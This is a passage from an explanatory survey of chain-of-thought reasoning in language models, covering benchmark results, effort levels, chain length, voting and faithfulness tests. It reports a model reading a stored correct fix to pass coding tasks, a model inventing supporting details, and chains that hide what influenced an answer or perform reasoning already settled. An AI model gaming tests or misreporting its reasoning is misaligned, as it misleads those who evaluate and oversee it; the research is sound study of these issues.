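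Switching reasoning off altogether gives a larger contrast. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested several models with reasoning on and off. The easy questions covered 72 subjects and the simplest MATH problems. The hard ones combined 11 kinds of puzzle with problems from AIME 2025 and a similar contest.

| Model | Easy, reasoning off | Easy, reasoning on | Hard, reasoning off | Hard, reasoning on |
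|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 32.1% | 58.3% |

On the hard questions, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a long chain of thought beat one with 235 billion parameters and reasoning turned off, but Aggarwal and colleagues had designed the test to show this. They kept only hard tasks on which the small model led by more than 10 points, and they required most of the easy questions to be ones that another model answered correctly in eight out of eight attempts. The table therefore shows how much the effect of reasoning can differ between two extreme kinds of question, but gives little evidence about its effect on the average question.

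Newer models also often solve more problems in total at higher effort, though they can miss some that they solved at lower effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels in eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond and two sets of computer tasks. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Inkling solved 21 questions at medium effort that it had missed at low effort, and missed 5 that it had solved.

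These counts are lenient because a GPQA question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. With four independent guesses among four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time, so chance could explain some of the changes in both directions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort. The model ran each task only once, so the difference of three could also be chance, but the results don't show that the last increase in effort helped.

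### Tasks that gain little

Extra steps can add little accuracy because the task is easy, because it needs no calculation, or because the steps don't address what makes it difficult. One of Aggarwal and colleagues' easy questions is how many centimetres long a 1-metre rod is. A model can answer this without a chain of thought, yet Qwen3-235B wrote an average of 1,632 tokens of reasoning on questions of this kind.

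Chain-of-thought prompting may add almost no accuracy on factual questions, even when a test requires combining several facts. HotpotQA asks questions that draw on more than one of the Wikipedia passages it provides. In Ariel and colleagues' study, chain-of-thought prompting raised the typical model's HotpotQA score by only 0.7 points.

Tasks about individual letters are hard for a different reason, which is that a token for a whole word doesn't show how the word is spelled. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models tasks such as counting characters and recognising palindromes (words that read the same in both directions). Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on the four easiest tasks, where it was already close to perfect.

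Reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at identifying palindromes from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had no solved examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt had four. The drop was mostly because the model failed to recognise real palindromes. Larni and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning interferes with a decision the model can already make well.

Reasoning can help with some spelling tasks. For words that span six or more tokens, models counted the characters correctly in 75% of cases with reasoning and 46.2% without. The two figures come from partly different models, so the gap may not be due to reasoning alone. No model could reliably copy out the characters between two given positions in a text of several hundred words. The best result was 6.75%, from a model that used reasoning.

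Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, but improved scores on most by more than 5 points. Scores barely rose on a creative writing test and on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photo was taken. Mathematics may gain more partly because a program can check the answers, which makes it easier to train on. Most benchmarks also have answers that are easy to check, so their average gain probably overstates the gain across everything people use models for.

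### Contaminated tests and long "direct" answers

GSM8K and MATH both date from 2021, so their problems and solutions have had years to spread across the web. Training on this material, known as contamination, can raise a model's scores both with and without a chain of thought, and can distort the difference between them in either direction. If the model has memorised a problem's final answer, it does better when answering directly, and the chain appears to add less. The chain appears to add more if the model has memorised the worked solution but can't recall the answer immediately.

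New questions are the best protection against memorised answers. For the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence collected or wrote problems that most of the tested models could not have seen in training, including word puzzles, coded messages and 41 questions from recent college courses. On the hard problems, reasoning models consistently beat their non-reasoning counterparts, which is good evidence that memorisation doesn't explain the whole advantage. However, the sets were small, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. The team had also removed course questions that almost every model could solve, and the new questions resembled those in older tests.

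Tools give a model another way to get answers without working them out. In a coding test called SWE-Bench Pro, the project's stored history can contain the correct fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked at this fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of the apparent gain from longer reasoning had come from finding the answer. Models can't look up answers this way in mathematics tests without tools.

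Model labels are also unreliable. Companies sell many "instruct" models as quick alternatives to reasoning models, but *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (Marie, 2026) found that several of them write thousands of tokns on AIME problems, including doubts and partial attempts. One small Qwen3 instruct model scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the earlier version with reasoning switched off. Using the instruct model as a baseline without a chain would therefore underestimate what long reasoning adds. Even in Aggarwal and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-235B wrote about 1,500 tokens per hard question with reasoning off and about 12,000 with it on, so the table shows the effect of lengthening a chain rather than adding one.

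The problem is likely to grow because, according to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. With these models, researchers can only ask for a direct answer or write the beginning of the answer themselves, and they need to report which method they used and how long the answers were.

### Results in late 2026

AIME is now much less useful for comparing the strongest models. By August 2025, the smaller gpt-oss model had scored 98.7% on AIME 2025 with tools. The larger gpt-oss model had scored 80.9% on GPQA Diamond with tools, so that benchmark still left more room for improvement.

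The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which avoids the ceiling of any single test. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024. Epoch AI calculated that the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

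The faster rise began when reasoning models appeared, but the index isn't enough to establish that longer chains caused all of it. The record for models without reasoning training ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the two rates mostly cover different periods. Later models also had better pretraining, and as an earlier section described, pretraining has sped up.

Unsolved problems are a harder test than benchmarks with an answer key, such as most of FrontierMath. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that the company withdrew the three over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or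 made progress on roughly 9%.

The model received a single prompt for most of the problems, so people did little to guide it while it worked. A single prompt can still start a very long chain of thought, but better pretraining or more reinforcement learning may also have improved the results, so it is not known how much the longer chains contributed. To measure this, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same problems at several effort levels, including one with no chain of thought.

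## When longer reasoning stops helping

A longer chain of thought gives a model more room to calculate, but also more chances to go wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the answer depends on every step, and the model never repairs an error. The chance that a chain of n steps is correct is then

pⁿ

If each step is correct with probability p = 0.99, independently of the others, a chain of n steps has no errors with probability p^n, which is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. The shortest chain would always be best if p were fixed, but a shorter chain has to do more work in each step, so p also depends on n.

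### Why a best length can exist

*When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two effects in one mathematical model. A chain divides a task into N steps. At each step, the language model may choose the wrong thing to work out next, with probability σ, or work it out incorrectly, with probability E. E is lower for smaller steps.

accuracy = α × [(1 - σ)(1 - E)]ᴺ

Here α is a constant independent of N. In the invented example below, α is 1, the task is a sum with 24 additions, σ is 1%, and E is t²/1000 for a step with t additions. For the stronger model, E is a quarter of that.

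| Steps | Additions per step | Accuracy | Accuracy of the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 42% | 85% |
| 2 | 12 | 72% | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 93% |
| 8 | 3 | 86% | 91% |
| 12 | 2 | 84% | 88% |
| 24 | 1 | 77% | 78% |

Splitting the sum into more steps helps at first because each calculation gets easier, but eventually the 1% risk at each added step outweighs that gain. Wu and colleagues proved that, in their theoretical model, the best number of steps is higher for harder tasks and lower for more capable language models.

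They also trained small networks on such sums. For sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with chains of 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Reinforcement learning then moved the network towards the 5-step chains. In a separate run on programming problems, it shortened the chains of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains had grown longer. Both results make sense if training on final answers favours whichever length succeeds most often.

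To test larger models, Wu and colleagues generated 60 solutions to each of 30 hard MATH problems. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 4 steps for one with 72 billion. The best length beat the longest by as much as 40 percentage points, but this is probably an overestimate, because picking the best length after seeing the results favours lengths that scored well by chance. A whole test may also have no single best length. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) found none for AIME, whose problems vary too much in difficulty.

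Wu and colleagues treat self-revision as one more way of dividing up a task and don't model it separately. Its effect can be estimated with the formula from the section on revision, assuming the model checks every step once. With p = 0.99, repairing 90% of the wrong steps and spoiling none raises the chance that a step ends up right to 0.999, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. If the model also spoils 1% of its right steps, the chain's success rate drops to 33%, slightly worse than with no revision. Revision can therefore raise a long chain's chance of success far above pⁿ, but only if the model rarely spoils correct steps.

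### Why long chains are more often wrong

In chemistry tasks, *MolecularIQ* (2026) found that failed responses were much longer than successful ones. This doesn't mean that shorter responses would have been better. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and writes 10,000 on hard ones and gets 40% right. Its long chains fail far more often, yet cutting them to 1,000 tokens might reduce accuracy on the hard questions to 5%. Difficulty causes both the length and the errors, so a raw correlation between length and accuracy is misleading. (Length doesn't always track difficulty, as the next section explains.)

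It is fairer to compare several chains for the same question. In *Don't Overthink it*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) generated 20 chains per question with four open reasoning models. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
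| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The models still used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of the questions as on the easiest third, but among chains for the same question, the shorter ones were more often right.

Even this comparison doesn't show that length causes errors. A chain may be long because the attempt went badly and the model kept looking for another approach. Wrong chains also contained more words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which fits this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 323 such words in its wrong chains and 188 in its right ones.

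To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to vary it. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the shortest, a random or the longest of ten solutions to each training problem. Its average accuracy in mathematics was 57.9% after training on the shortest solutions, 56.3% on random ones and 56.0% on the longest. These differences are much smaller than those in the table, but this was a weak test because the model trained on the shortest solutions wrote only 6% fewer tokens than the one trained on random solutions.

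Other work suggests that accuracy peaks at a moderate length. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked the responses to each question by length. For a distilled R1 model, the second-shortest responses were the most accurate on MATH, and the fourth-shortest were the most accurate on GSM8K. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found such a peak only on questions that a model sometimes solves. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions at almost every length, and low on the hardest ones at every length.

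Longer reasoning can also directly reduce accuracy. According to *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026), Gema and colleagues found a systematic decline on some tasks in 2025, particularly when models were prone to distraction.

### One long chain or many short ones

Instead of lengthening one chain, a developer can have the model answer several times and take the most common answer, which is called majority voting. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five attempts are right is

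10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If a model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting over five attempts lowers its accuracy to 32%. Voting doesn't help if every attempt makes the same mistake. When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

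Hassid and colleagues combined voting with their finding about short chains. They started several chains at once, stopped the rest once three had finished, and took a vote among those three. For the same number of tokens, this beat ordinary majority voting in all four models. With DeepSeek-R1 and a limit of 100,000 tokens per question, the advantage was about 4 percentage points.

On some problems, many short chains can't replace a long one. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied a task with two separate networks of the same shape. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, a starting node and two end nodes, and has to say which end node the starting node is connected to. Guessing is right half the time.

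In the simplest version, each network is a single path. Mirtaheri and colleagues treat a chain of thought as a series of lookups that each reveal the neighbours of one node. They proved that if the number of lookups is less than about half the number of connections in the path, the chain does no better than guessing. Taking a majority vote over several such chains doesn't help, because combining random answers gives another random answer.

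A harder version has a series of junctions, each with a short and a long route to the next. If the shortest path has D connections, one chain with slightly more than 2D lookups almost always succeeds. A chain with slightly fewer than 1.5D lookups does barely better than guessing, and the number of these chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions, so one chain about a third longer can do as well as exponentially many shorter ones.

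The proof assumes that a model explores the graph one node at a time from the starting node. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that this is unproven for transformers, but their experiments are consistent with it. They trained small models to write out a path as evidence for their answer. On the largest graphs, a model trained on complete searches, including dead ends, always wrote a valid path. A model trained only on shortest paths never did when it wrote its most likely tokens. Its success rate matched that of a random walk, which would take the shortest path on these graphs about once in 768 attempts.

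Reasoning models with 32 billion parameters needed about 1,000 tokens on a smaller graph before they did better than guessing. Once the chains were long enough, extra attempts began to help, and could help more than spending the same tokens on longer chains. This is compatible with the results on short chains, because even the shortest chains in Hassid and colleagues' mathematics tests averaged about 5,800 to 12,800 tokens, depending on the model.

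### Questions that depend on facts

More reasoning steps can't supply a fact the model never learned. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without access to outside information. One test was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010.

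For most models, longer thinking didn't reliably improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did improve, mainly because their smallest token budgets had cut the reasoning off before it was complete.

Switching thinking on had a much larger effect. GPT-5 answered 20.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly at minimal effort, where it wrote no reasoning tokens, and 41.4% at low effort, where it wrote an average of 477. Wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%, so the model wasn't just guessing more often. Its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. One question is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. A model may know both facts and still need a written step to connect them.

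Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with a result from information theory, the data-processing inequality. For a given question,

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

where A is the correct answer, R the response, M the trained model, and I the amount of information that one gives about the other. However long a model reasons, its response can't contain more information about the answer than the model itself does. The inequality doesn't determine how many steps it takes to retrieve what the model knows, but the experiments suggest that a few hundred tokens are often enough.

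Longer thinking also made several models more willing to answer, though most had been told to answer only if they were sure. On SimpleQA, 95% of the new errors that gpt-oss-20b made at high effort were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one chain, the model went from a tentative "maybe in 2005" to near certainty after inventing supporting details. Majority voting, by contrast, reduced wrong answers in all five models tested, mostly because they declined more questions, but it rarely improved accuracy.

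Longer reasoning can still help when a model has a search tool, because searching can bring in new information. On questions that require hard-to-find documents, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it could search. Without search, its accuracy stayed the same even when it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens.

Even with web access, higher reasoning effort doesn't always help. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports scores on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding datasets and checking facts. FutureSearch's *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance* later added Claude Sonnet 4.6.

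| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% |

FutureSearch suggests that models at high effort doubt good early findings and turn to less and less useful sources. It gives no margins of error, and with about 150 tasks, differences of one or two points could be due to chance. The first three models scored no better at higher effort, but their scores aren't strong evidence that it made them worse.

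### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. They used puzzles whose size they could vary without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ - 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present.

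"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't have the same reasoning training. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Long reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero with or without long reasoning. Near that point, the reasoning models began to shorten their reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

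Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised three main objections.

- **Output limits.** At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full solution with 12 disks but not with 13. Models sometimes stopped earlier by choice. One wrote that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."
- **Impossible puzzles.** River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the study counted these cases as failures.
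- **The form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The main result still held, as models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes only one or two thousand tokens. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, so most of these failures can't be due to a model cutting its list short. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

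Lawsen's program test shows that the models knew the method, a standard textbook example, but not that they could carry it out move by move. The Apple results are good evidence that these models couldn't reliably carry out long, exact procedures in text, but much weaker evidence that their reasoning in general was an illusion.

Accumulating error explains part of the failure. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the puzzle at 10 disks, labelled them in random order to rule out memorised solutions, and asked only for the first c moves. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors build up. But a constant error rate per move can't explain Apple's results. If one move in 40 went wrong, five-disk puzzles would succeed only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks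 than with 10. So the error rate must depend on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves.

Newer models still have this problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. It describes a sharp collapse in performance on Tower of Hanoi once the solution is too long for a model to keep track of the disks.

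Yet a language model can solve the same puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, if each move is handled separately. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split the solution into single moves and had the model answer each one repeatedly until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. Software carried the position from one move to the next, so each chain of thought had to get only one move right. Suppose each attempt is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case for voting. Requiring a lead of three votes would then give a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four would give a 99% chance.

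## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model that does better with a chain of thought doesn't necessarily get its answer from the steps it wrote. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Nobody can fully observe that process in a large network, so researchers test for two properties that a faithful chain should have. The first is causal dependence, the extent to which changing the written steps changes the answer, and the second is disclosure, which means that the steps mention whatever influenced the answer.

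Trace validity, or whether the steps form a correct derivation, is separate from whether the answer depends on them. A student can copy an answer from a neighbour and attach a flawless proof. The table uses invented responses to the egg problem to show how a response can have some of the three properties and lack others.

| What happens | Causal dependence | Disclosure | Trace validity |
|---|---|---|---|
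| The model has memorised 18. It writes the correct sums but would answer 18 whatever they said. | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The model writes 3 + 4 = 6, gets 10 eggs from that and answers 20. | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The prompt mentions that a friend got 18. The model writes that it will trust the friend, but would have answered 18 without writing anything. | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The prompt mentions that a friend got 20. The model writes that Janet bakes with three eggs, gets 20 and never mentions the friend. Without the chain, it would have answered 18. | Passes | Fails | Fails |

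The chain in the last case would fail a hint test, which the next section covers, because it leaves out the friend. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) took chains that had failed such a test, replaced each with three dots, and counted the original chain as faithful if the answer changed, as it would in the last case.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a chain

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They generated 100 chains of thought per question, each about four sentences long, and altered them in four ways.

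- **Cutting the chain short.** The model had to answer after only some of the sentences. If its answer already matched the final one, the remaining sentences hadn't changed it.
- **Adding a mistake.** Another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the tested model continued from there. A different final answer suggests that it used the altered sentence.
- **Paraphrasing.** A model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the chain. If the original wording had contained a hidden code, this should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy stayed almost the same.
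- **Filler.** Dots replaced the whole chain. As an earlier section described, they didn't help, so the benefit of the chains didn't come from extra computation alone.

The last two columns of the table give the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the chains.

| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
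|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logical arguments) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

An answer can depend on the chain of thought without being more accurate as a result. On LogiQA, chains often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have introduced nearly as many errors as they corrected.

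The low figures for ARC Easy are harder to interpret. The model got 4% of these questions wrong with a chain and 4% wrong without one. Whenever the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, so they can differ on at most 8% of questions, whether or not the model used the chain. An unchanged answer may mean only that the question was easy. Someone who adds 7 and 8 on paper would still get 15 without the paper, but this doesn't mean they ignored what they wrote.

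Lanham and colleagues also varied difficulty directly by having models add between 2 and 16 numbers. Writing a chain changed the answer less often when the sums were easier and when the models were larger. On seven of the eight question sets, it also changed the largest model's answer less often than that of a model with 13 billion parameters. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But the results would look the same if larger models used their chains just as much and could also reach the same answers without them.

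Inserting a mistake into the chain creates a different ambiguity in reasoning-trained models. If the model corrects the mistake, its final answer stays the same because it used the chain. Researchers therefore have to read what the model wrote after the mistake before concluding that the model ignored it.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a finer test to 16 models. It measures necessity, the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency, the share of sentences that each lead to the original answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question. A chain in which every step matters and no single step is enough would have 100% necessity and 0% sufficiency. The table gives results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and for GSM8K.

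| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning with low necessity "decorative" if the chain doesn't improve accuracy, and "scaffolding" if it does. But many chains that work well should show low necessity on this test. Deleting "16 - 3 - 4 = 9" from the egg problem leaves "9 × 2 = 18", which already contains the answer. Deleting the second line leaves only one multiplication to do. Neither line would count as necessary, even if the model could not have reached 18 without writing both.

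Such redundancy could explain GPT-5.4's 0.1% on reviews. They reply that this would take a thousand independent routes to the answer, but two are enough. If each route leads to the answer by itself, breaking one doesn't change the answer, and the review itself is always available as a second route.

The high figures for o4-mini have a different problem. Reviews have only two possible labels, so random guessing would match the original answer half the time, but single sentences did so in only 1.6% of cases. The model probably often returned nothing that the software could read as an answer. Such errors can greatly change the results. When the answer-reading software was corrected on a news classification task, Claude Opus's measured necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%. Kimi K2.5's apparent gain from reasoning on GSM8K, from 2% to 96%, may also reflect such errors, since its direct answers on the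 reviews were scored as right only 3% of the time.

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning makes individual steps matter, but their sample doesn't support this well. The R1-Distill models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's chains rather than through reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, has the lowest necessity on GSM8K in the table.

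### Reading the answer before the text gives it

Researchers can also leave the chain unchanged and track when its final answer becomes predictable. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b in three ways at many points in each chain.

- A probe read it from the hidden states. Probes that used a single position did little better than chance, so this one learned which earlier positions to combine.
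- The model itself had to answer immediately from the unfinished chain.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the unfinished chain and named an answer only if the text had already indicated one.

On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers usually matched the final answer from the start, long before the answer was evident from the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

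Boppana and colleagues call a chain performative if the model keeps writing as though it were still working out an answer that its hidden states already contain. In one example, an MMLU question about the meaning of "New World Order", a probe of the model's hidden states gave one option a probability of over 90% from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

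A second example shows that an early prediction can still change. On a question about Python code, the probe's confidence in the answer for Python 2 rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed. If a later check confirms the early answer, the check may look as if it was only for show, even though it could have changed the result.

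In smaller models, the MMLU answers also became readable to the probe later in the chain. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain. This fits Lanham and colleagues' experiments, where the chain mattered more when the question was hard for the model.

DeepSeek-R1 signals a change of mind more often when it is uncertain, but it also does so when it isn't. On MMLU, 2.0% of its steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or backtracking in chains where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other chains. The researchers found that these remarks did not consistently come before or after a shift in the probe's prediction.

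The probe can also save computation. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a threshold of 80% halved the number of tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

### Whether late steps lose their influence

If answers often form early, the last part of a chain should matter less. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They changed one step, removed everything after it and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer shrank:

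loss = 100 × (margin with the intact chain - margin with the altered chain) / |margin with the intact chain|

The margin is the score of the right answer's token minus the highest score of any wrong one. If it falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A negative loss means the change made the model favour the right answer more strongly.

On GSM8K, the average loss was about 97 for Llama 3.1 8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 61 for Gemma 2 9B. On logic puzzles with invented words, such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus," Gemma got 99% right but its average loss was -52, so it evidently didn't need its chain of thought for these puzzles.

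Ye and colleagues report that influence peaks 70 to 85% of the way through a chain and that later steps add little or do harm. Their detailed results vary more than this. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K, at step 9 to 11 of 12 on a task with nested brackets, and at step 11 of 16 for Gemma on the logic puzzles. For the other two models, the last of the 16 logic steps had the most influence, so the claim about later steps doesn't apply there.

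The method also can't separate a step the model ignores from one it no longer needs. When the altered step comes late, the earlier steps are intact and may already determine the answer. The experiments used three small models and 100 problems per task, so the range of 70 to 85% roughly describes their results and isn't a safe place to cut chains in general.

### Which sentences change the outcome

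Deleting a sentence from a finished chain leaves the later sentences in place, including those the model wrote only because of the deleted one. A plan such as "convert the number to decimal first" can look useless in this test, since the conversion remains after the plan is deleted. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having the model write the rest of the chain again.

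The researchers generated 100 continuations from just before each sentence and 100 from just after it, then measured how much the final answers differed between the two sets. From the first set, they used only continuations that replaced the sentence with one of different meaning. They tested a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters on ten MATH problems that it solved in 25 to 75% of attempts. They used one right and one wrong chain for each problem, for a total of 20 chains averaging 144 sentences.

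Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, changed the answers more than calculations did. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most.

A problem that asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has shows where the difference comes from. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three bits, so the right answer is 19. In its 13th sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to 19. Continuations that include this sentence are right far more often. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

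Some attention heads also focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. The sentences they favour tend to influence later text more in the resampling test, but the correlation is weak (0.22). These results come from one model on problems of medium difficulty, so the ranking may not hold for easy questions, where no single sentence is likely to change the outcome.

### Right answers after invalid steps

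Whether a chain is valid is hard to check in ordinary language. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each path, the training data listed the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the open cell n with the lowest value of

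f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) estimates the number left to the goal. A program can replay such a list and detect any step that breaks the rules.

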